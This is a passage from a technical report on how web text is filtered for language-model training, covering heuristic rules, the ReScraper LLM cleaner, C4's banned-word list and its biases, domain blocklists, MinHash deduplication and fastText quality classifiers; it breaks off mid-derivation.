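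A rule that removes 20% of the text and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. Deleting text at random has an expected efficiency of 0. The team also checked what each leading rule would delete before adopting it. The final rules removed 15% of the science text and 18% of the code, compared with 68% of general English text. These rules are probably fairer to technical writing, but they give up the neutrality that Penedo and colleagues wanted, because the thresholds depend on how a language model scores quality.

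There is less evidence about viewpoint. The only bias check Penedo and colleagues report measured toxicity, and RefinedWeb scored about the same as The Pile. Their tool defines toxicity as rude or disrespectful content, which they note doesn't cover social biases. They wrote the line rules after looking through the data, so the rules reflect their own judgment of what counts as clutter. Gopher's removal rates also vary by region among English-language pages. The claim of neutrality therefore holds for two texts in the same format, but it doesn't mean the rules remove equal shares of different groups' pages.

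### What a language model would have kept

*ReScraper*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in September 2026, checks the rules' decisions. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to rate whether each of 5,000 English web pages belonged in a training dataset once its menus and other clutter were gone. Depending on the rule, the model rated 31–65% of the pages that the rule had dropped as worth keeping.

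The model labeled 3,495 of the 5,000 pages (70%) as worth keeping, so if a rule dropped pages at random, about 70% of them would have that label too. A rule is therefore much better than chance if 31% of the pages it drops are labeled worth keeping, but barely better if 65% are.

The model's judgments could be wrong in several ways:

- It saw more than the rules did. It read the whole page and was told to ignore the clutter, while the rules saw only what an extractor had returned. If the extractor lost the article and returned a list of headlines, the rule was right to reject that text, and the fault lay with the extractor.
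- Its standard was generous. The instructions told it to keep anything a reader could learn from, including short and informal text, and even pages that would need rewriting first.
- It could not check facts or see the rest of the dataset. A fluent article full of falsehoods could pass, and so could the hundredth copy of a press release.
- It may have preferences of its own about style, dialect or politics. The study didn't test for these.

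The first two would make the rules look worse than they are. The result still fits the Portuguese evidence that rules delete usable articles along with junk. A second measure also supports this. RefinedWeb's rules dropped 30% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that rates educational value, scored at 1 or more out of 5, while ReScraper kept 95% of them. But that comparison favours ReScraper because its developers used the same classifier to decide which pages it should learn to rescue.

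### Keep, edit, delete or rewrite

ReScraper replaces both the extractor and the rules with a single small language model. Its input is all the text on the page, menus included, with a number on each line. The model lists the lines that are not part of the main content, and a simple program removes them. The model then chooses one of four operations:

- **Keep** leaves the remaining text as it is.
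- **Edit** removes further lines, or a few words within a line. On a page about house prices, it cut the author's closing invitation to send an email and left the rest of the paragraph.
- **Delete** discards the page.
- **Rewrite** replaces the page with a new version, for cases where there is real information but cutting alone can't make the text readable.

The model learned this from examples produced by three other models: Dripper for extraction, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B for keeping, editing and deleting, and a paraphrasing model called RePro for rewriting. Rewriting was deliberately raised to 30% of the examples in the last stage of training. It was less common on the test pages, where ReScraper deleted about 29% and left 56% unchanged or lightly trimmed, so it rewrote or heavily edited about 15% at most.

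This approach suits the hacked newspaper page. Qwen's instructions were to delete pages that contained only gambling spam, but to cut only the offending block when foreign-language filler appeared in an otherwise English document. If ReScraper learned these rules correctly, it would remove the Indonesian gambling links and keep the dam report.

ReScraper can also recover articles that an extractor has missed. In one of the study's examples, the extractor resiliparse returned a list of trending headlines instead of a news agency's report on climate change and water in Africa. Two other cleaning systems had only that list, so they kept some of the headlines, while ReScraper kept the report because it had the full page.

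The main drawback is the amount of computing required. ReScraper needed 494 hours on advanced AI chips to process 18 million pages. At that rate, a monthly crawl of two billion pages would take about 55,000 hours, while heuristic rules run on ordinary computers. A large developer can afford to run a language model on every page, but the expense probably explains why many datasets still rely on counting.

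### Do the rules produce better models?

The usual argument for filtering is that models trained on filtered text do better on tests. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text from different stages of RefinedWeb's processing and averaged their accuracy on six tasks. For a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy was 52.7% before the rules, 54.3% after them and 56.2% after deduplication. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.8%.

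The same rules helped less on other datasets. They raised model accuracy by 0.4 points on one version of OSCAR, a multilingual web dataset, by 0.5 on C4 and by 0.8 on The Pile. On a later version of OSCAR, they removed 40% of the data and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Deduplication helped every time, but the researchers found no strong link between how much the rules removed and how much a model improved.

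*ReScraper* compares several sets of rules on the same pool of English pages. Each score below is an average over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how many times the largest model went through its data.

| Cleaning method | Unique tokens | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
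| No rules | 17.7 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 3.2 |
| C4's rules | 5.1 billion | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 billion | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 7.9 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 billion | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 7.5 |

C4's rules did worse than no rules at the two larger model sizes, by 1.2 and 3.9 points. RefinedWeb's rules did worse than none at the smallest size, and FineWeb's made no real difference at the largest. Small gaps mean little, because the smallest model's score typically varied by about 0.4 points when the researchers repeated its training.

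Repetition may explain much of C4's poor result. Its rules left so little text that the largest model was trained on all of it 11 times, and models eventually learn less from repeated text than from new text. A developer with all of Common Crawl could find more pages instead. But in languages with few pages, strict rules force developers to repeat text, so C4's result is a fair warning there.

The comparison between RefinedWeb's rules and ReScraper is easier to interpret, because both left about 7 billion tokens. ReScraper's lead of roughly 2 points at the two larger model sizes must come mostly from which text it kept and how it changed that text. Deleting bad pages still mattered. Without the delete operation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 27.3 to 25.0.

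Strict rules seem to remove text that helps models with some tasks. At 1.4 billion parameters, C4's rules raised the score for commonsense reasoning from 28.2 to 33.1, but lowered the score for symbolic problems from 18.0 to 12.6 and for reading comprehension from 15.7 to 2.3. FineWeb's rules, which include most of C4's, also lowered the symbolic and reading scores. The symbolic scores probably fell because rules about punctuation and brackets remove formulas, code and lists.

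Models may not need such clean text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares filtered and unfiltered versions of a small pool of about 670 million tokens. RefinedWeb-style rules left only 13% of the pool. The paper concludes that training is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. If that also holds for large models, developers could relax the rules and keep more mixed pages without losing much performance.

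### What rewriting can do to an author's viewpoint

ReScraper rewrites pages in which a real article is buried in promotion or broken up by menus, so these pages are the most likely to lose their author's wording, even if their information is kept. This may affect small publishers that depend on advertising more than it affects others.

The rewriting instructions require the new version to keep every name, number, date and example, and to add nothing. They don't cover tone, irony or the author's position. They also call for clear English, which would remove dialect and non-native phrasing. Qwen's editing instructions, by contrast, require awkward or non-native wording to stay exactly as it is.

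The researchers checked the rewrites with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The average was 0.89, and almost every rewrite scored above 0.80. This is good evidence that rewrites stay on topic, but weak evidence that they preserve a viewpoint. For example, "police attacked the protesters" and "police clashed with the protesters" are worded similarly but differ on who was to blame. The checks used in preparing the training examples would not catch such a change, because the researchers discarded a rewrite only if it was empty, contained stray text from the paraphrasing model, or was less than a fifth or more than three times as long as the original.

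Editing can also shift a viewpoint by leaving something out. Qwen's instructions included seven worked examples that the researchers took from UltraX. In one, a news text describes police stopping "an illegal gathering" and says that "citizens fled the scene". The cleaned version keeps the police action but drops the fleeing citizens. The researchers acknowledge that this example and two others reword text in breach of the instructions, and report that only 0.43% of the first-stage training examples changed or added any text. But that figure excludes deletions such as this one. An audit based on removal rates wouldn't detect the deletion either, because it would count the page as kept.

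## Banned words and blocked sites

Counting rules don't measure what a page is about, but developers also want to keep pornography, abuse and fraud out of their data. The two easiest ways to do that are to search the text for banned words and to block whole sites by address.

### One listed word deletes the page

For C4, Google's researchers deleted every page that contained any of more than 400 listed words, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. They took the list from Shutterstock, an image library that had compiled it to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its search box. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock acknowledges that the choices are subjective and gives its test: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for a search box, where a wrong match removes one suggestion, but in C4 a wrong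 match removes a whole page.

The rule applies regardless of the word's meaning or position on the page. C4's text came from WET files, so the rule checked readers' comments and advertisements as well as the article. If one of the dozen comments under the invented dam report contained a listed swear word, the rule would delete all 600 words of the report. A pornographic link injected by an attacker could do the same, unless C4's line rules removed the link before the word check. The gambling links would probably pass, because the list consists mostly of sexual terms and slurs.

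Many of the words also have innocent uses. When Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran the list on pages from 2024 for *What Are They Filtering Out?*, the five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and "sex" appears in most articles about same-sex marriage.

### What the 2021 audit found

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured what the word list removed by building C4 twice from the same crawl, once with the list and once without. Pages that appeared only in the version without the list were the ones it had deleted. Few audits have such a clean comparison, because most developers never publish what they discard.

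They first took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The rule clearly removed far more than pornography, but the other 69% of deletions weren't necessarily mistakes, since a page in a political group can still be abusive.

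They then searched for 22 kinds of words that refer to people's identities. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

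The last test was of dialect. A model estimated which of four varieties of American English each page most resembled:

| Label | Share of pages that the word list deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

One reason may be that the list includes slurs that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without offence. The list does not distinguish these uses from offensive ones.

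None of these tests measured viewpoint. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage both use the words that trigger the rule, so the audit cannot show which side had more content removed.

### How far to trust the dialect labels

The dialect model learned from 60 million tweets, using their locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It therefore associates words with the racial and ethnic makeup of the places where people tweeted them. Web pages are usually much longer than tweets and have a different style. The model also has to sort English from anywhere in the world into four American categories.

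For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the model had labelled as that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect on 44.7% of pages where the model's probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, but on only 23.0% of pages where it was at least 0.9, so the model was least reliable when it was most confident. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. One was in Hawaiian Creole, and another that the study quotes looks like Nigerian Pidgin.

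The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, not for pages by Black authors. Rap lyrics, which often contain listed words, seem to explain only a little of the gap. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 pages labeled African American English in the version of C4 without the word list and 280,604 in the version with it, a removal rate of 37%. They used the same model as the 2021 audit and don't explain the difference from 42%. Nearly 15% of the pages in the first group and 12% in the second shared phrases with known hip-hop lyrics. Leaving those pages out lowers the removal rate only to about 35%. The effect of lyrics could be larger, because no collection of lyrics is complete.

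So the disparity is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful. But the word list is not the main reason C4 has so little African American English, because only 0.11% of pages had that label before the list was applied, compared with about 0.07% after.

The list also missed much of what it was meant to block. Of the remaining C4 pages that the readers recognised as containing the dialect, they judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to imitate, often because they contained misspelled or asterisked versions of listed words. The readers frequently disagreed about this, so the figure is only a rough guide.

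### Why long pages suffer most

Dodge and colleagues published the size of both versions, which is enough to work out how long the deleted pages were:

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Deleted by the list (the difference) | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

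The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that survived. The totals are rounded, so the true average for deleted pages could be anywhere from about 1,320 to 1,480 tokens.

An any-word rule tends to do this because every additional word is another chance of a match. If each word on a page has a probability *p* of being on the list, a page of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is a listed word:

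- A 600-word article has a 6% chance of deletion.
- The same article with 2,000 words of comments has a 23% chance.
- A 5,000-word investigation has a 39% chance.

Real pages don't follow the formula exactly. Listed words come in clusters, since an erotic story may contain dozens and most articles contain none, so the risk rises more slowly with length than the formula suggests. Some deleted pages may also have been long for other reasons, such as being collections of erotic stories. Still, the word list is clearly more likely to delete long pages, while RefinedWeb's 5% limit on flagged lines is more likely to delete short articles. A pipeline with both rules would risk deleting short articles with a lot of clutter and long articles with a lot of comments.

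But length probably doesn't explain the dialect gap. In a sample from another web dataset, Deas and colleagues found that pages labelled African American English were shorter on average than those labelled White-aligned.

### RefinedWeb's answer: block the address

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web data. When Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb two years later, they cited the audit's findings on medical and legal pages as a reason to filter adult content by web address alone.

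A French university maintains a list of 4.6 million domains, originally so that universities could block them. About 99% of the entries are adult sites. The list has 42,445 entries for phishing and malware, but only 1,365 for online casinos and 390 for hate and racism.

The researchers tested the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They then checked by hand every domain with more than 4,000 matches. Fewer than 100 were harmless, such as blogging platforms and pop culture news sites, but these were so large that they made up a significant part of what the list would have removed. The researchers took them off the list.

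That check was efficient, but it could only find large mistakes. If someone had wrongly listed the small Indonesian newspaper, and the test data contained only 3,000 of its pages, nobody would have reviewed the listing.

A second filter looks for words in the address itself, in three levels of severity:

- **Strict:** the address contains an unmistakable term anywhere, even inside a longer string. One match is enough to block the page.
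- **Hard:** the address contains a term such as "porn" or "xxx" as a whole word. One match is enough.
- **Soft:** the address contains a term such as "sex", "webcam" or "escort". The page is blocked only if there are at least two matches.

The soft level keeps much of what C4's rule deleted. An address ending in "same-sex-marriage-ruling" has one soft match and passes. But many news sites put the headline in the address, so the filter would still remove reports at "parliament-debates-porn-law" and "webcam-sex-trafficking-trial".

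The two approaches make different mistakes:

| Page | C4's word list | RefinedWeb's address filters |
|---|---|---|
| News article with one listed word in a comment | Deletes it | Keep it |
| Medical page about sexual health | Probably deletes it | Keep it, unless its address has too many matches |
| Article on a hacked site with pornographic spam in its text | Probably deletes it | Keep the article and the spam, unless the domain is listed |
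| Harmless post on a blogging platform that is wrongly listed | Keeps it | Delete it, along with the rest of the platform |
| Abusive page on an unlisted site that avoids listed words | Keeps it | Keep it |

Address filters are usually a better choice than word filters for pages that mix real articles with spam, because clutter in the text can't trigger them. The drawback is that one blocklist entry can remove an entire publication. This does help developers who want to exclude particular publishers, as when the TildeOpen team blocked Russian state propaganda.

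### What happens without the word list

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) tested C4's rule. They ran four sets of filters on the same part of a 2025 crawl and trained a small model on an equal amount of text from each. Each model's score is its average over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Filters | C4's word list | Tokens left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and language only | No | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
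| The same plus page-level rules | Yes | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| The same plus line cleaning and extra quality rules | Yes | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| The same without the word list, plus six more line-cleaning rules | No | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The last step changed both the line-cleaning rules and the word list. Line-cleaning rules only remove text, so the additional 6.2 billion tokens must come almost entirely from dropping the word list. Those tokens make up 23% of the final text, close to the 21% that the list removed from C4. The list seems to remove about the same share of text from a 2025 crawl as from a 2019 one.

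The effect on quality is less certain. The score rose by 0.77 points, but the new line rules may have caused the increase, and the researchers trained only one model on each version. There is no sign that dropping the list made the model less capable, but the tests didn't measure whether it became more likely to produce offensive text, which the list was meant to prevent. The line rules, which Gowtham and colleagues describe as a replacement for the word list, target things like cookie notices, menus and dates rather than offensive language.

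FLUX filters by web address instead, using the same French university's list. The list removed 12,057 pages, which FLUX reports as 0.26% of tokens. These figures don't match the reported starting total of 424.9 billion tokens. They would fit a sample of about 6.4 billion, so they may come from a smaller test. Either way, the address list removed far less text than the word list did.

Another reason FLUX still tends to remove mixed pages is that it keeps RefinedWeb's 5% limit, which removed 6.5 million pages, about 15% of those that had passed every earlier filter.

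### Softer ways to use a word list

Some developers still use word lists but apply them less strictly. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German-first language model for phones, uses the German and English versions of Shutterstock's list. Its filter removes a page only if profane words make up too large a share of the text. One swear word in a comment under the dam report would be less than 0.2% of the words, and a long article would be no more likely to be removed than a short one with the same proportion of swearing.

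A different solution is to use the list only to choose which pages to examine more closely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. Pages with few or no listed terms, about 92% of the main training data, pass without further checks. A trained classifier determines which of the remaining pages to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, so saving computing is not a strong reason to delete pages on a single match. Whether this approach would be fairer for offensive language depends on the classifier, which could have its own biases.

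### Whose mentions harm filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared C4's word list with a list of slurs and three trained classifiers, all used to filter harmful text. In five samples of about 103,000 English pages from a 2024 crawl, they found the sentences that named people with Wikipedia entries, then grouped those people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group is based on country of birth but also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, so it only partly overlaps with the Global South.

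| People mentioned | Removed by C4's word list | Removed by the classifier used for Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% | 0.7% |

C4's list removed by far the most mentions. None of the other four harm filters removed more than 0.9% of any group's mentions. All five removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men, and usually more often. But C4's list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, so this test does not support the idea that the list singles out the Global South.

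Some of the gender gap exists because the filters remove sexual content, as intended. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Their test covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia entry. It also removes single sentences, while C4's rule deletes the whole page, so the rule's real effect on mentions was probably larger.

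Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The researchers trained one quality filter to prefer pages popular on Reddit. It removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of identities. They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. C4's list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The shares were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans.

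These figures are percentages of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, not of all sentences about each group. The last one means that C4's list caught 99.3% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans. The study doesn't report how often sentences about each group were flagged, so we can't calculate removal rates from it.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these came from a review that praised two characters, a young lesbian and an African American drag queen. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower.

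The students' reasons for keeping text come closer to viewpoint than anything else in these studies. For 54 sentences, they wrote that removal would lose a political opinion. In the example given, the writer accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. None of the four training-data filters flagged it, but all three guardrails tested did. Guardrails check what users and models write after training. One example can't show whether the filters remove text for its viewpoint, but this result fits how they work. They look for slurs, sexual terms and abusive language, so they are more likely to remove a political argument for its vocabulary than for its conclusion.

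## Duplicate removal when pages share a template or an article is syndicated

Unlike word lists and blocklists, which check each page separately, deduplication compares pages, so whether an article is kept can depend on what else is in the crawl. A pipeline may delete an article because its page has the same menu and footer as another article's page. It may also keep many copies of one article because each site surrounds it with different clutter.

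Developers deduplicate partly because language models memorise text that they see many times. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 61,000 times in C4. A model trained for one pass on C4 copied 1.9% of its output from the training data in passages of at least 50 tokens, compared with less than 0.2% for a model trained on a deduplicated version.

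### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so most pipelines use MinHash, which compares short fingerprints instead. Penedo and colleagues describe the version they used for RefinedWeb:

1. **Sequences.** The program removes capitals, punctuation and accents, then lists every run of five consecutive tokens. Treating each word as one token, "the dam will flood three villages" contains two runs: "the dam will flood three" and "dam will flood three villages".
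2. **Similarity.** The Jaccard similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences on both pages together.
3. **Fingerprints.** A hash function turns each sequence into a random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals *s*. The program repeats this with 9,000 hash functions.
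4. **Bands.** It splits the 9,000 numbers into 450 bands of 20. Two pages match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one band.
5. **Clusters.** If page A matches B and B matches C, all three join one cluster. The program keeps one page at random and deletes the rest.

All the numbers in a band of *b* agree with probability *s*ᵇ. With *r* bands, the probability of at least one full agreement is:

P = 1 − (1 − *s*ᵇ)ʳ

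With RefinedWeb's 450 bands of 20 hashes (*b* = 20, *r* = 450), the chance of a match is about 2% at a similarity of 0.6, 76% at 0.75 and 99.4% at 0.8. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a setting with 14 bands of 8 hashes, which takes less compute but has a less sharp cutoff, with a 56% chance of a match at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8.

### Different articles in the same template

Suppose a news site publishes two unrelated 100-word briefs, and the extractor leaves the same 400 words of menus and notices on both pages. The pages share about 400 of their 600 distinct word sequences, so their similarity is about 0.67. The chance of a match is 13% with RefinedWeb's settings and 43% with FineWeb's. With a 900-word template, the similarity rises to 900/1,100, or about 0.82. A match is then nearly certain with RefinedWeb's settings and has a 96% chance with FineWeb's. When the pages match, the pipeline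 deletes one of the two unrelated articles.

These approximations count words instead of five-token sequences and assume that the briefs share no phrases, but they show that short articles are again the most vulnerable. A match becomes likely (76%) when the template is about six times as long as each article, which means 600 words of template text for a 100-word brief but 3,600 for the invented 600-word dam report.

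On a site with many such pages, the 13% understates how many are removed, because the pipeline groups matching pages into clusters and keeps only one page from each. If it compares 100 briefs in the same template, each will match about a dozen others on average, and those matches will probably link nearly all 100 into one cluster.

In RefinedWeb, each of the eight largest duplicate clusters had hundreds of thousands of pages. Several consisted of junk such as cookie notices, but one contained pages from an opera shop's website that had different content and the same large footer. Removing the template during text extraction prevents such matches, because pages with different content then have almost no chance of matching. RefinedWeb used trafilatura, one of the better extractors, but it left the footer in.

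A second check can catch some false matches. Lee and colleagues calculated the true similarity of each candidate pair, required more than 0.8, and then compared the full texts. Penedo and colleagues skipped this step because they had plenty of text and mainly wanted to catch more duplicates. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* verifies the similarity. A 0.8 limit would keep both briefs with the 400-word template but not with the 900-word one, because the true similarity of those pages is 82%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a full-text comparison, but the developers sometimes skipped it for highly repetitive clusters, where pages that share a template are likely to be.

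### Cutting the passage and keeping the page

Exact-passage removal deletes repeated text and leaves the rest of the page. Lee and colleagues join the whole dataset into one long string, then sort every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Identical passages end up next to each other in this list, called a suffix array, so one scan finds them all. They count only matches of at least 50 tokens, twice the length at which they had already found no false matches.

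For the two briefs, this method would remove the template and keep both articles. But it often runs too late. RefinedWeb, Olmo 3 and *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, all use MinHash before they remove repeated passages or lines, so one brief may already be gone. The pipeline in *TildeOpen LLM* removes repeated lines first, which is safer for mixed pages. It then deletes any document in which more than half the paragraphs are duplicates, however short those paragraphs are.

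Passage removal can also damage an article. RefinedWeb removes every copy of a repeated passage, including the first. If three newspapers quote the same 80-word government statement in otherwise different articles, all three can lose the quotation, and a critic's reply to it may no longer make sense. Lee and colleagues warn that text crediting a source is often repeated, so removing duplicates could leave a model to learn the content without the attribution. Olmo 3's passage removal also targets short, unique fragments left between deleted passages. This is sensible for a date inside a template, but it might also delete a one-sentence news item between a menu and a footer.

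*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of copies to distinguish templates from text worth keeping. After MinHash had removed near-duplicate pages, the researchers split the remaining documents into lines. Lines that appeared more than 20 times still made up 11.1% of the text and were mostly templates, advertisements and legal notices. Lines that appeared two to four times made up 21.8% and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted articles.

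The method therefore deletes long and common passages more aggressively than short and rare ones. Its formula leaves at least 10 copies of a 128-character sentence that appears in 40 places, but may leave only one copy of a sentence of the same length that appears in 1,000 places.

They tested it on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational:

| Deduplication | Average score on eight tests |
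|---|---|
| None beyond the original dataset's | 51.89 |
| MinHash only | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then the new passage method | 52.90 |
| The new passage method only | 52.92 |

MinHash removed 84% of the text but made no real difference to the score once the passage method was in use. This suggests that developers could stop deleting whole pages and keep both briefs. The result might not hold for longer training. The models were trained on only 295 billion tokens from a pool of 6.28 trillion, so their training data would have contained few copies of most pages even without deduplication.

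### The same article on many sites

News articles are duplicated unusually often. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in 13.6% of RealNews, a dataset of news articles, compared with 3.0% of C4. Many of the duplicates were the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting.

Deduplication reduces the weight of text repeated across many pages. Suppose 40 newspapers print a government press release and one publishes an investigation that contradicts it. The raw crawl contains 40 copies of the release and one of the investigation, while perfect deduplication would leave one of each.

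In practice, small differences let copies through, since changing a single word alters up to five sequences. The same formula gives approximate chances of a match for two copies of a 600-word article:

| Difference between the copies | Similarity | RefinedWeb's settings | FineWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site adds 100 words of its own clutter | 0.75 | 76% | 77% |
| One newspaper cuts 200 words from the end | 0.67 | 13% | 43% |
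| Each site adds 200 words of its own clutter | 0.60 | 2% | 21% |
| One newspaper changes 30 scattered words | 0.60 | 2% | 21% |

A shared template makes different articles on one site look alike, but when an article is syndicated, each site's template makes its copy look less like the others. More copies of a press release therefore probably survive duplicate removal if it appears on messy sites than on clean ones.

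*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) measured how much reprinted news varies. In American newspapers from 1930 and 1974, pairs of articles from the same original had an average similarity of only 0.23, far too low for MinHash to match them. Scanning errors explain some of that, but the researchers found a similar problem in about 13 million online news articles from C4. A neural network trained to recognise reprints put 902,019 of these articles in duplicate clusters, while a strict hashing method found 81,994. In a sample of the clusters that only the network found, 20% were wrong, too few to explain the gap.

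Copies also survive because developers often deduplicate a dataset in parts. Penedo and colleagues split Common Crawl into 100 parts and compared pages only within each part. If 40 copies of a press release were spread across those parts at random, they would land in about 33 of them, and one copy would survive in each. Of 100,000 copies of a spam page, at most about 100 would survive. Deduplicating in parts therefore removes nearly all copies of mass spam but few copies of a story that ran in 40 newspapers. *DataComp-LM* reports that a single pass over its own reconstruction of RefinedWeb, which had been deduplicated in 16 parts, would have removed another 45% of the documents.

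FineWeb's developers deliberately allow repeats across crawls. They first deduplicated all 96 crawls together, starting with the newest. In one crawl from 2013, this left only 10% of the text, and that text was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. They got better results by deduplicating each crawl separately.

Removing duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls favours widely reprinted text. Suppose each page has a 20% chance of being in any given crawl. Over 50 crawls, an investigation published on one site would appear in about 10, while a press release published on 40 sites would appear in practically all 50, even if MinHash caught every duplicate within each crawl.

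Pipelines also differ in which copy they keep. RefinedWeb and FineWeb keep one at random, PLLuM keeps the first or highest-rated copy, and the Beam pipeline selects by source priority and document quality. If a state news agency's article appears on its own site and 39 others, random selection keeps the agency's page only one time in 40, so a count of the agency's articles by web address would usually miss it.

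### How FineWeb2 repeats text that had duplicates

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual dataset that uses duplicate counts to decide how often a model should see a text. Its pipeline keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates across all crawls in a language and records the cluster's size. It then applies heuristic rules and calculates the share of pages they remove at each cluster size.

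The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so the model trains on those pages 10 times. Sizes with a removal rate above the language's overall rate get a weight of 1, and the others fall in between. In French, the rules removed both pages with no duplicates and the most heavily duplicated pages at higher rates than the overall rate. Most other languages the researchers checked had a similar pattern. The weighting generally improved models' test scores.

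A moderately reprinted article can count up to 10 times as much as one that appeared once. This restores some of the weight that deduplication took away, although a press release with 40 identical copies would count at most 10 times. If newspapers edit the release enough that the copies fall into several clusters, each version gets its own weight.

An article that isn't widely reprinted can also gain weight by staying on one newspaper's site for years, because the counts include the same page captured in different crawls. The weights also depend on rules about clutter and repetition, which don't measure whether a text is accurate or independent.

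Vinagre and colleagues favour reprinted text more directly in their Portuguese dataset. They suggest optional weights that rise with the number of duplicates but are capped for very large clusters, which are often spam or boilerplate.

### The effect on the mix of news sources

None of these papers measures how deduplication changes the balance between news outlets or countries. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' list of the RealNews sites with the highest shares of near-duplicates. Content aggregators are especially common on the list. On product-reviews.net, 92% of 73,403 pages were near-duplicates. But the list covers only the most extreme sites and doesn't show which sites' copies were kept.

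It is therefore unclear whether deduplication favours news agencies over local newspapers, or one country's press over another's. An auditor would need to know which pages were in each cluster, including the deleted ones. Vinagre and colleagues' software makes this possible because it can label each duplicate with its cluster instead of deleting it.

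## Trained quality classifiers and the text they were taught to prefer

After deduplication, the remaining pages usually go through one more filter, a quality classifier trained on examples of good text. The simplest classifiers weigh every word on the page, so an author's style and the surrounding clutter both affect the result.

### How fastText scores a page

fastText is a small, quick text classifier that Facebook released in 2016. To build the DCLM dataset, the researchers behind *DataComp-LM* trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. In training, fastText learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, plus one set of weights. It then scores a page in four steps:

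1. It looks up the vector of every word and word pair on the page.
2. It averages the vectors.
3. It multiplies the average by the weights and adds a constant. The result is the raw score, *z*.
4. It converts the raw score to a probability that the page belongs with the good examples: P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, +2 gives 88% and −3 gives 5%. Because the first three steps only average and weight, a page's raw score is the average of its words' individual raw scores, and the calculation doesn't separate an article from the spam around it.

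### What spam does to an article's score

The effect on a mixed page follows from those steps. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the article alone would have a raw score of *a*, the spam alone would have *s*, and spam makes up a share *f* of the words. The page's raw score is then about

z = (1 − f)a + f·s

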